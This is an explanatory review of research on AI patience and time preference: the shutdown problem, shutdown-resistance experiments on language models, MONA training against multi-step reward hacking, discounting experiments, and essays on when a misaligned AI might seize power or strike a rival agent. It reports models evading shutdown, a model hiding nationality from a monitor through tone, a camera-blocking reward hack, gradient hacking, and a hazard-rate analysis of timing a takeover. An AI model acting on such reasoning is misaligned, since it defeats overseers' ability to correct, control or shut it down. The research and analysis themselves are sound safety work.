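Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that patience makes this harder, because a more patient agent will give up more to influence whether anyone presses the button.

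The proof describes each possible course of events by how well the agent achieves its goals at each step, and makes four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer (Option Set Independence).
- It is indifferent between two courses of events if it does equally well at every step in both and shuts down at the same time (Pareto Indifference).
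- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (Transitivity).
- Given any two prospects, it either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good (Completeness).

The remaining condition is patience itself, meaning that the agent will sometimes accept less at an earlier step for more at a later one.

Thornley illustrates the result with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 facts at step 1. A step without discoveries is worth nothing to it, so discovering 50 facts and then none is no better than discovering 50 facts and then shutting down. So it must prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts followed by a shutdown. To prevent the shutdown, it would use all the resources it would otherwise have used to find the 50 facts.

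An exponential discounter would make this trade if its γ were above about 0.495. With a γ of 0.99, it would give up as many as 99 facts at step 1 to stay on and find the 101. An agent that would rather shut down than carry on has the opposite incentive, and may give something up to get someone to press the button.

The theorem is about how much an agent would be willing to give up to tamper with the button, so it doesn't show that the agent will do it. Even a patient agent will leave the button alone if tampering requires a large enough sacrifice. Thornley therefore finds it "promising" to train impatient agents by giving them less reward for later discoveries, but he warns that impatience also makes agents less useful. An agent with no patience would care only about the next step, which lasts no longer than one action, and to us it would seem to be "flailing wildly". The approach works only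 if an agent can be patient enough to do its job while tampering still requires a larger sacrifice than the agent would make.

### Whether a patient agent would refuse to stop

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, published in June 2026, questions whether results like these show that dangerous agents would be hard to switch off. It responds to another of Thornley's theorems, which doesn't involve patience. According to that theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running and has no objection to tampering as such will try to stop the button from being pressed.

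The reply is that being asked to stop can change what an agent prefers. A dog may want to eat something it has found, but still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that respects its principal's wishes could prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences has a reason to stop.

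If this is right, patience could sometimes make an agent easier to switch off. Suppose an owner warns an agent that its work will cause a disaster in five years. A patient agent that cares about people has a strong reason to stop, but an impatient one may carry on because it gives little weight to anything five years away. The case for impatience is therefore strongest if developers can't be sure of giving agents good goals.

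Thornley thinks developers can't be sure that training will stop an agent from blocking access to its shutdown button. They could punish the agent whenever it did so, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they had punished. It could still make threats, build a decoy button or persuade another agent to do the blocking. A patient agent would also put more effort into finding a method that nobody had thought of. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* answers that an agent that doesn't do everything people want may still care enough about them not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

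The same paper discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that involves patience more directly. They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training, and assume that it is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. If γ is high enough, most of these goals can favour avoiding shutdown. The assumption is hard to accept, because it implies that an agent trained not to steal goats and garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake.

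Experiments on language models do not settle the matter either. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to shut themselves down. The models may have been trying only to finish the task, which would require no concern for the distant future.

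Another approach is to make agents neutral about how long they run. Thornley's proof depends on Completeness, so an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one could escape its conclusion. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made a run last longer. The agents learned to choose the length almost at random, then collected nearly as many coins as possible in that time. Such an agent can still be patient within a run, because it can pass up a nearby coin to reach several distant ones.

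*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this neutrality carries a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 1,000, an agent that chooses each half the time will average about 500, while an agent that only wanted coins would always choose the long run and get 1,000.

### MONA: one step at a time

A low γ makes an agent neglect all later results, including the ones its developer wants. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind try to avoid this by leaving the foresight to an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of the usual discounted sum of rewards, MONA trains an agent to maximise only

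r₁ + a₁

where r₁ is the reward for the present action and a₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much that action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another AI system.

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and could spend a day relabelling the shelves. With ordinary training, it can learn to do this because it is rewarded when later deliveries go faster. With MONA, it learns to do this only if the overseer judges beforehand that new labels will help. The agent can then act about as patiently as its overseer, although training never rewards it for what happens next week.

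MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the MONA objective has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It therefore has no reason to prepare a hack for later, and by the same logic no reason to save money or guard against a future shutdown. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

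The researchers tested the method in three settings, giving MONA and ordinary training the same rewards in each. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for testing the program thoroughly. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on separate, better tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

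In another experiment, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then use its rewritten version to decide on the loan. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA model scored lower, but about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

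The last setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid world where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both, while the fully short-sighted MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with very inaccurate approval they could find a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking.

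MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging each action before seeing its outcome. In the loan task, the researchers also tried letting a frozen model make the decision and using the result as the approval. The agent then learned to reveal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the reward hacking returned.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the original team's released results for a neural network trained on this task. The network hacked the reward 91.5% of the time with ordinary training, but never did with MONA, which led it to behave as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures come from the original data, so they are not an independent replication.

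Heath also ran new experiments in which a trained classifier replaced the perfect overseer. The agents did not hack, but in the best run with a calibrated classifier, the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails at a task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

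### The case against short-sighted agents

Short-sighted agents may be poor at long projects, because some good plans look pointless until they succeed. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have struggled to find it, because an overseer would have had to see its value in advance. MONA could still outperform people, since it is often easier to recognise a good plan than to invent one. Developers could also let the agent maximise its rewards over the next few steps and use the overseer's approval to cover everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, however, longer horizons improved performance but also made reward hacking more common.

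Impatient agents may also take reckless gains. An agent with a γ of 0.5 would accept a gain of 1 now even if it caused a loss of 1,000 ten steps later, because it would value that loss at only about 0.98. The threat of a shutdown ten steps later would hardly deter it. MONA offers some protection, because an overseer who foresees the harm can withhold approval. It doesn't help when the overseer misses the harm, or when one action is enough to earn an undeserved reward. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

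An agent trained with a short horizon also may not have one in deployment. Language models learn to predict one token at a time but can write coherent paragraphs, and the coin-collecting model showed how an agent's goal could extend beyond the episode. MONA removes the incentive that training gives for multi-step hacks, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't attempt them.

Gunter and colleagues offer a partial answer for agents that already shut down reliably. Suppose every nearly optimal way of pursuing an agent's reward leads it to shut down within an average of N steps. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, an agent that performs close enough to the best possible level will shut down within an average of N + 1 steps. The result doesn't cover agents that can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that they can leave, and even a tiny change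 to the environment can create such a state. The proof also requires developers to know what reward the agent is pursuing, so it doesn't help if the agent has learned a different goal without their knowledge.

Even if short horizons worked, competing developers would have reason to lengthen them. A company whose agent can manage a factory for a year will probably win customers from one whose agent needs approval at every step. But some of the extra reward from longer horizons comes from reward hacking, which customers don't want. In the programming task, a customer who ran the better tests would have chosen the MONA model despite its lower reward.

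Farquhar and colleagues suggest MONA for special cases in which even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. For example, a bank that had to keep nationality out of its lending decisions might accept somewhat worse predictions to do so, even if its competitors did not. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

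## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards

A developer can't be sure what time horizon a model has after training, so researchers have given trained models a choice economists also give people, between some money now and more money later. Models looked less patient than people in some experiments and several times more patient in others. In one large test, their choices implied discount rates close to ordinary interest rates.

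### Early experiments

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, had nine models choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years. One question offered $920 now or $1,000 in one month. The researchers put 217 such questions to each model 100 times, looked for the immediate sums at which it chose each option about equally often, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to these points.

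The analysis included only models that passed a competence test, which required them to value money less the later it arrived and to prefer some money later to no money now. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. Four of the six that failed preferred $0 now to a positive sum later, which looks more like confusion than impatience.

All three remaining models discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with a similar design. The curve matched GPT-4's choices almost exactly but explained only 57% of the variation in Gemini's, so no single value of k describes its choices well. Ross and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models were repeating answers from published experiments in their training data.

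*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested whether an instruction could change how patiently a model chooses. Twelve models each read a list of eight choices between a sooner and a later payment, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first question at which they would switch to the later payment. The researchers used this number to calculate how much of its value the later payment kept for the model, which could range from 62% to 95%. They compared the answers of models told to be "future-oriented" with those of models told to be "present-oriented".

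Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, two models that reason before they answer, came close to the largest possible difference. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, and a small Llama model answered almost at random. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini were also more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. They chose patiently when told to act as an AI agent, which Mazyaki and colleagues take to mean that these models consider themselves future-oriented. The models may instead have been playing a role, as they did with the finance minister.

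The stakes in this experiment were too small for it to detect much patience. A payment that keeps 95% of its value when delayed by four weeks would, at the same rate, keep only about half when delayed by a year (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), so even the most patient answer the test could record would be far too impatient for anyone with a savings account.

### Less money for a longer wait

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both the delay and the size of the later payment, and estimated how each affected a model's choices. They used the formula

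P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × d + b_r × r)

where d is the delay, r is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent when the sum in brackets is zero, so the extra payment it needs is

r = −(b₀ + b_d × d)/b_r

For someone who dislikes waiting, b_d is negative and b_r is positive, so the required extra payment rises with the delay. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, it fell as the delay grew, as if a lender charged 10% interest on a one-month loan but only 5% on a one-year loan. No ordinary discount function, exponential or hyperbolic, produces this pattern. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the required payment rose with the delay, although the model hardly discounted at all over short delays.

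Qwen3-4B made these choices with its reasoning switched on. Tak and colleagues had found that models that reasoned before answering had more consistent preferences in general, and they considered models without reasoning too inconsistent for this kind of analysis. But reasoning evidently did not give Qwen3-4B a sensible way to value delay.

### Choosing on behalf of a user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose, for a user, between $100 right away and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120. Each model explained its reasoning and answered every question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time.

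The researchers then found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The rates ranged from a little under 4% for OpenAI's small models, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows eight of the models. A reliability of 1 would mean that a single interest rate explained every choice.

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
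| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 |

A model with a discount rate of 4% would wait a year for anything above about $104 rather than take $100 now, and one with a rate of 11.4% would wait for anything above about $112. Someone who discounted at 33% a year, the corrected average for people, would have turned down every one-year offer in the experiment. The models were clearly more patient with the user's money than most people are with their own in a laboratory.

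These results are more trustworthy than the earlier ones because Fish and colleagues checked them. When they told a model which interest rate the user wanted it to apply, it chose correctly at least 90% of the time, even when the two options were almost equally good. They also varied the user's name, using 36 different names, and this hardly changed the answers of the six models they tested. Differences between models accounted for about 98% of the variation in the interest rates implied by the answers.

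A single yearly rate can hide how discounting changes with the length of the delay. Fish and colleagues mention earlier evidence that language models discount hyperbolically. In those experiments, from 2025, models chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later, and the hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better. If the models in *EconEvals* also discounted hyperbolically, their yearly rates would be above the reported figure for a one-month delay and below it for a five-year delay. A model that discounts hyperbolically can still be patient or impatient, depending on k, the discount parameter in the formula. A reward loses half its value in ten days if k is 0.1 per day, and in 27 years if k is 0.0001 per day.

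### A questionnaire designed for people

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. They estimated k for four models without a persona and compared the results with published figures for people. Under the hyperbolic formula, delaying a reward by 1/k days halves its value.

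| Who answered | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 40 |

On these figures, the models were five to eight times more patient than the control group. But in a second experiment in the same paper, the two Qwen models looked less patient than the control group. For each question, the researchers searched for the later sum at which the model would switch from taking the money today to waiting, up to 20 times today's sum. The median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, so a reward would lose half its value in 56 days for Qwen3-4B and 18 days for Qwen3-8B.

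The second set of figures isn't reliable either, because it leaves out the questions where the search found no switching point. For Qwen3-8B, that was 19 of the 27 questions. The two methods would agree if the models had steady discount rates, so their disagreement suggests that neither model has one.

The models' written reasoning supports this. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in a week, partly citing possible inflation, and still chose the $31 when the later sum was $620. When told to answer as a heroin patient, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, giving nearly identical reasons for both choices. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had at once, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control. In that role, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original questions. People addicted to heroin usually answer these questions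 impatiently, so the model was probably imitating stories about recovery.

Some models' choices were also unstable in the investment test described earlier, in which the later option would miss the deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each of 30 models 960 versions of the test. When the deadline was two years away, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 changed its answer every time they swapped the order of the options. With no deadline, it gave the same answer in 92% of cases. A test without deadlines would have made the model's preference look stable.

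The frontier models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in at least 94% of cases for deadlines of one to five years. With a fifty-year deadline, when both options would pay out in time, GPT-5.4 did so in 73% of cases.

### Time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choices about time. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers ran the model on two prompts with different deadlines, copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the choice changed. Copying activations in the second half of the network had the largest effects, and layer 24 stood out under several methods.

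They then tried to change the model's preference directly. They trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term prompts by their activations, and it was 99% accurate at layer 26. They used it to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to "more long-term", then added that direction while the model was running. At layer 22, this made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. Subtracting the direction made long-term answers less likely. Adding it also shifted the model's free writing from dealing with immediate problems to planning strategy, but the quality of the writing declined when the direction was added more strongly.

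Steering worked much less well at layer 26, where the classifier was most accurate. Information about time can therefore be easy to read from a layer but have little effect on the model's answer.

This direction may not represent patience. The same layers carry unrelated information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, and some of them mattered mainly when the prompt stated a deadline. The model also often failed to account for a payment arriving too late. Steering might just make it choose whatever sounds long-term, including a payment that misses the deadline. Repeating the investment test with the steering switched on would help check this. If steering makes the model more patient, it should wait more often when waiting increases the return, but not when waiting gains nothing.

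### Waiting one minute at a time

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one treat now or two if they waited. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the child's part in 19,200 runs. At each simulated minute it could eat the marshmallow, which earned 1 point and ended the run, or wait. Waiting until the end, about 20 minutes, earned 2 points.

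The model waited to the end in 75.9% of runs and ate at the first opportunity in 12.5%. In the remaining runs, just under 12%, it waited at first and gave in later. Discounting alone can't explain why it gave in later. With 19 minutes to go, an exponential discounter waits if 2γ¹⁹ is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.964 per minute. As time passes, the two points get closer while the one point stays immediate, so waiting becomes more attractive. This is also true for a hyperbolic discounter, so an agent of either kind that was willing to wait at the start should never give in.

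A simpler explanation is that the model had a small chance, each minute, of giving in. An average chance of about 0.7% a minute after the first decision would produce the observed number of failures. This matters little over 20 minutes, but an agent with the same chance each day would have less than a 7% chance of lasting a year without giving in. An agent on a long project therefore has to be consistent as well as willing to wait.

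The role the model played had a much larger effect. In most runs, the researchers gave it an age and a level of desire for sweets. Its odds of eating in any minute were 66 times higher when it played a child than when it played an adult, and 97% lower when its character was neutral about sweets than when its character craved them. When it was given no age or level of desire, it waited to the end in nearly every run. The overall figure of 75.9% therefore reflects the roles the researchers chose more than the model itself.

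Two less expected results were that the odds of eating the marshmallow were 22% lower when the model could not see what other agents were doing, and 42% higher when it had to ask itself questions before deciding. People became more patient when they had an hour to think about a task, but having to deliberate seems to have drawn the model's attention to the marshmallow. Writing out its reasoning likewise led Qwen3-4B to refuse very large later sums.

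### Why the results conflict

To show how much the results disagree, the table gives what $100 due in a year would be worth today according to each set. The questionnaire's delays are mostly weeks or months, so its one-year figures are rough extrapolations from the fitted curves.

| Result | Value today of $100 due in a year |
|---|---|
| Models choosing for a user (Fish and colleagues) | $89 to $96 |
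| Models answering the questionnaire (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | $52 to $63 |
| The two Qwen models, searching for a switching point | $5 to $13 |
| People in the questionnaire's control group | $17 |
| People at the corrected average rate of 33% | $75 |

On the questionnaire, Claude would need about $158 in a year to give up $100 today. When choosing for a user, the Claude models needed only $105 to $112. The human figures also vary widely. The models were more patient than the control group, and that comparison is fair because both answered the same questions. But the same models would look less patient than people if we compared them with the human average across many studies.

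Newer models account for some of the difference. The three models that Ross and colleagues could analyse came out in 2023 and early 2024, and most other models from that period failed the competence test. Models have since become more consistent, but not always more patient. In *EconEvals*, the implied rate fell from 11.4% to 5.3% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, but rose from 5.4% to 11.3% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

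The format of the question can matter as much as the model. Two Qwen models looked patient when offered fixed sums, but impatient when the researchers searched for the point at which the models switched between the sooner and later reward. Small changes in wording matter less for capable models, at least when only the user's name changes.

It also matters who the model is choosing for. Ross and colleagues simply told their models to pick one of two sums. A language model has no use for $1,000, so it may answer as it predicts a typical person would. A model choosing for a user may act more like a financial adviser. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to losses depended on whether it was playing a person of a certain age or advising one. That experiment was about risk, but the model's role could also affect its choices about delay.

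The experiments differ in all three ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. It would help to ask the same model the same questions three times, having it choose once for itself, once for a user and once as a typical person.

### Whether the rates measure patience

The rates in *EconEvals* are close to what people can earn by saving or investing, so the models may have been doing a financial calculation. If so, their answers might reflect the return they assumed on savings rather than their pure time preference, as can happen when people choose between sums of money.

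The models applied whatever rate they were given, so they can do this calculation, but they may not do it when nobody mentions a rate. Telling a model what savings earn could test this. If its implied rate is 2% when savings earn 2% and 15% when they earn 15%, it is calculating. If its implied rate is still 5% when savings earn nothing and prices are stable, something else is making it discount.

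Another test would use outcomes that nobody can invest. Suppose a model had to choose between preventing 100 days of illness this year and 104 next year, with equal certainty and equally healthy patients. A model that chose the 100 days would show something closer to pure time preference. People are less patient about health than about money, so a model that imitated them should be too, but a model that only applied interest rates to money might not discount health at all.

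### What patience in action would look like

Most of these experiments record only a model's stated choices. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model would act on those choices. Even in the marshmallow experiment, waiting only required the model to answer "I wait" about 20 times.

Better evidence would come from an agent that gives up something useful for its task so it can do better later. Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop for a year, and its principal wants as much profit as possible by December. In January the agent can spend half its cash on a refrigerator. It would then buy less stock and lose money until spring, but earn more after that. The simulation's designer can work out the most profitable plan and compare the agent's choices with it.

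One such purchase would not be enough, because the agent may just like buying equipment. The researchers would also have to change the conditions:

- If the shop will close in March, the agent should not buy the refrigerator.
- If there is a high risk of fire, it should want a larger return before it buys.
- If a supplier offers a quick profit every week in exchange for the refrigerator, it should keep refusing.

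An agent that passed all of these tests would show that it can foresee a later benefit, respond to risk and stick to a plan. The researchers could then estimate its pure time preference by leaving out the instruction about December and measuring how much later profit it requires to accept a given loss today.

A different part of *EconEvals*, by Fish and colleagues, comes closest to this. Agents bought equipment over 100 rounds without knowing how effective each product was. Trying an unfamiliar purchase can mean a worse result in that round but provides information for later ones. Newer reasoning models tried more different purchases than o3-mini, an older one. This could be a sign of patience, but the instructions told the agents to explore thoroughly, so the newer models may only have been better at following instructions.

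## How competition and the threat of replacement shorten horizons

An agent with no pure time preference may still have good reason to act today, because its developer could replace it before next year or a rival could take what it has saved. Both dangers raise its hazard rate, which here is the chance in any given period that it loses the benefit of waiting.

### Acting now or waiting

Suppose an agent wants a government to create a nature reserve, and parliament will vote on the proposal only once. If the agent spends two years gathering evidence first, the proposal has a 50% chance of passing. But there is only a 40% chance that the agent will still be running, with the same goal, in two years. If nobody else would take up the proposal, waiting gives the reserve a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4). The agent should therefore act now only if the proposal has a better than 20% chance of passing today.

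A 40% chance of lasting two years is realistic. The median service life of commercial models implies a constant hazard rate of 47% a year, which would give a model about a 39% chance of lasting that long.

If the agent can choose any date, it should wait as long as the yearly percentage increase in its chance of success is greater than its hazard rate. Suppose the chance is 5% today and rises by 5 percentage points a year until it reaches 100%. The first year's rise doubles the chance, but the rise from 50% to 55% increases it by only a tenth.

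| Hazard rate per year | Best time to act | Chance of success at that time | Overall chance, including the risk of not lasting that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | After 19 years | 100% | 68% |
| 10% | After 9 years | 50% | 20% |
| 47% | After just over a year | 11% | 6% |
| 100% | At once | 5% | 5% |

The essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* applies similar reasoning to an AI that secretly wants to seize power. It suggests that the AI would weigh how much waiting improves its chances against "goal decay", the gradual change of its goal during training. The AI might then act while it was still likely to fail, whereas people often assume it would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. The first attempt could therefore come from a weaker system than people expect and be easier to defeat.

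This assumes that the AI weighs these risks well. One reader of the essay replied that early systems might not, so some would act too soon and others would wait too long. Another reader expected any system with a real chance of success to be fairly rational.

### What the agent could lose by waiting

The table lists the main hazards and what drives them.

| Hazard | What drives it | What the agent could lose |
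|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developers correct faults and add skills | Its goal |
| Retirement | Newer models need the same hardware | Its ability to act |
| Stronger successors | Developers compete to build better models | Its influence, if the successor wants something else |
| Rival agents | More developers can build capable agents | The opportunity it was waiting for |
| Seizure | Owners, governments or thieves can take its assets | Its savings |
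| War | States fear falling behind their rivals | Its hardware, and perhaps everything else |

The effects of retraining are especially hard to predict. When a goal makes no difference to reward, as with the coin-collecting models, training creates no pressure to change or keep it, so it may change as a side effect of other updates. The agent could try to protect its goal by manipulating its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, but existing work suggests this is extremely difficult. An agent that can't protect its goal this way while it is still too weak to act has a reason to hurry.

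*Can the AI afford to wait?* guesses that retraining is a bigger danger to the agent than all dangers from outside the training process combined, such as a company abandoning the model or a crisis in the whole industry. But the agent can do less about those outside dangers, so they would limit its patience even if its goal were secure. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, waiting a year to raise its chance of success from 90% to 91% would not be worthwhile, because the chance of surviving the year and then succeeding would be only about 89% (0.91 × 0.98).

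A change of goal may be only a partial loss. Suppose the nature-reserve agent has a 40% chance of lasting two years, and if it doesn't, a successor will propose a reserve that the agent considers half as good. If a proposal made in two years has a 50% chance of success, waiting is worth as much to the agent as a 35% chance of the full reserve (0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5)). The agent should therefore wait if its proposal has a 30% chance today.

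Small changes can still add up. If an agent lost a tenth of what it valued in each round of retraining, it would have about 35% left after ten rounds. Each new version would judge the next change by its own altered goal, so it would see only another small loss. An agent that planned to accept five changes and then act could not be sure that its fifth version would follow the plan.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of states fighting before one of them develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. An agent whose data centre was in one of those states could lose its hardware and be destroyed, even if it had no part in the war and its own plans were safe.

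### Stronger successors and rival agents

Copies can help an agent's goal survive, but they can also be rivals. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of an agent that wants to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends. An exact copy would want to maximise the amount the copy bends, so the two would compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards an agent for what it does itself.

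A more capable successor could be a greater threat. Suppose a developer rewards two agents for making paperclips, but the first comes to value bending metal and the second casting it. The second agent may make more paperclips, but the first would consider the metal wasted. Salib concludes that an agent able to improve itself would probably wait until it knew how to pass its goals on to the improved version. He thinks passing on goals is harder than building a better system, so he predicts that progress would pause at roughly human ability "if AIs have their way".

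If developers build a stronger system anyway, the agent may have to act on its goals before that system arrives. The same concern that would make it cautious about improving itself could therefore make it hasty in other ways.

Rival agents can have a similar effect. Suppose a port awards a contract every year, choosing at random among the bidders that meet its standards, and an agent can afford only one bid. If the agent's chance of qualifying grows by 50% a year while the number of qualified bidders grows by 20%, waiting a year raises its chance of winning by a quarter (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). If the number of qualified bidders grows by 80% instead, waiting lowers that chance by about a sixth, so the agent should bid now.

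This holds whether the agent's present chance of qualifying is 40% or 1%. The deciding factor is whether the agent is improving faster than the competition is growing. Agents that are falling behind have the most reason to hurry, so those least likely to succeed may be the first to try something risky.

### The argument for waiting decades

Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a highly advanced AI with hostile intentions might hide them for a very long time. It would gather resources and trust while people came to depend on it for energy, finance and health care. By the time it acted openly, people would be unable to resist it. He suggests that waiting decades might hardly matter to such an AI because it could be functionally immortal.

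Yampolskiy and *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagree mainly about how safe the AI would be while it waited. Yampolskiy assumes that the AI and its goal would survive and that its advantage would grow. *Can the AI afford to wait?* predicts that developers will keep changing the AI and may abandon it. In the earlier table, an agent with a 2% hazard rate waits 19 years, while one with a 47% hazard rate waits little more than one year.

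This disagreement remains even though AIs do not age, because the main danger to them is replacement. An AI would be better protected if removing it meant shutting down the power grid. But a grid may depend on AI without depending on one particular model, and its operator could replace that model like any other software. An AI that could prevent this for decades would already be largely outside human control. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore more convincing for an AI that has secured its position than for one that its developers can still retrain.

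### Why the side that is losing power may strike first

Two agents in a dispute over a resource could divide it and avoid the damage a fight would cause. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon argues that states sometimes fail to make such bargains, in part because a state that is becoming stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new power to demand more later.

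*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) develops this argument with a model that also works for AI agents. Suppose an older and a newer agent share a data centre that supplies 100 units of computing power a year. A fight would permanently destroy a fifth of this supply and give the winner the remaining 80 units a year. The older agent has a 70% chance of winning this year, but that will fall to 30% next year, when the newer agent gets an upgrade.

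If the older agent fights now, it can expect 56 units a year (0.7 × 80). If it waits, the most it can get this year is all 100 units. From next year, however, the newer agent could expect 56 units a year from fighting, so it would accept no less in a bargain. That would leave the older agent with at most 44 units a year. With a yearly discount factor of δ, the older agent should fight now if

56/(1 − δ) > 100 + 44δ/(1 − δ)

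This is true if δ is above about 0.79. In general, Powell shows that a sufficiently patient side will fight if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the other side's chance of winning and d is the share of the resource that fighting destroys. Here the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2.

Patience makes the older agent more likely to attack, because the 12 extra units it can expect each year are eventually worth more than the 44 it gives up this year. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 would take the 100 units and accept less later, as would one that expected its developer to retire it next year whatever happened. The threat of replacement can therefore prevent a fight, unless winning would also remove the threat.

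Fearon emphasises that the declining side may fight because it fears the bargains it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a future attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had good reason to break that promise once it was stronger. This made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

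A large advantage from striking first can also make a truce hard to keep. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. The prospect of dealing with each other again does not deter an attack, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Two AI agents could face the same problem if either could permanently disable the other with a surprise cyberattack. Secure backups would reduce the danger by letting the victim retaliate.

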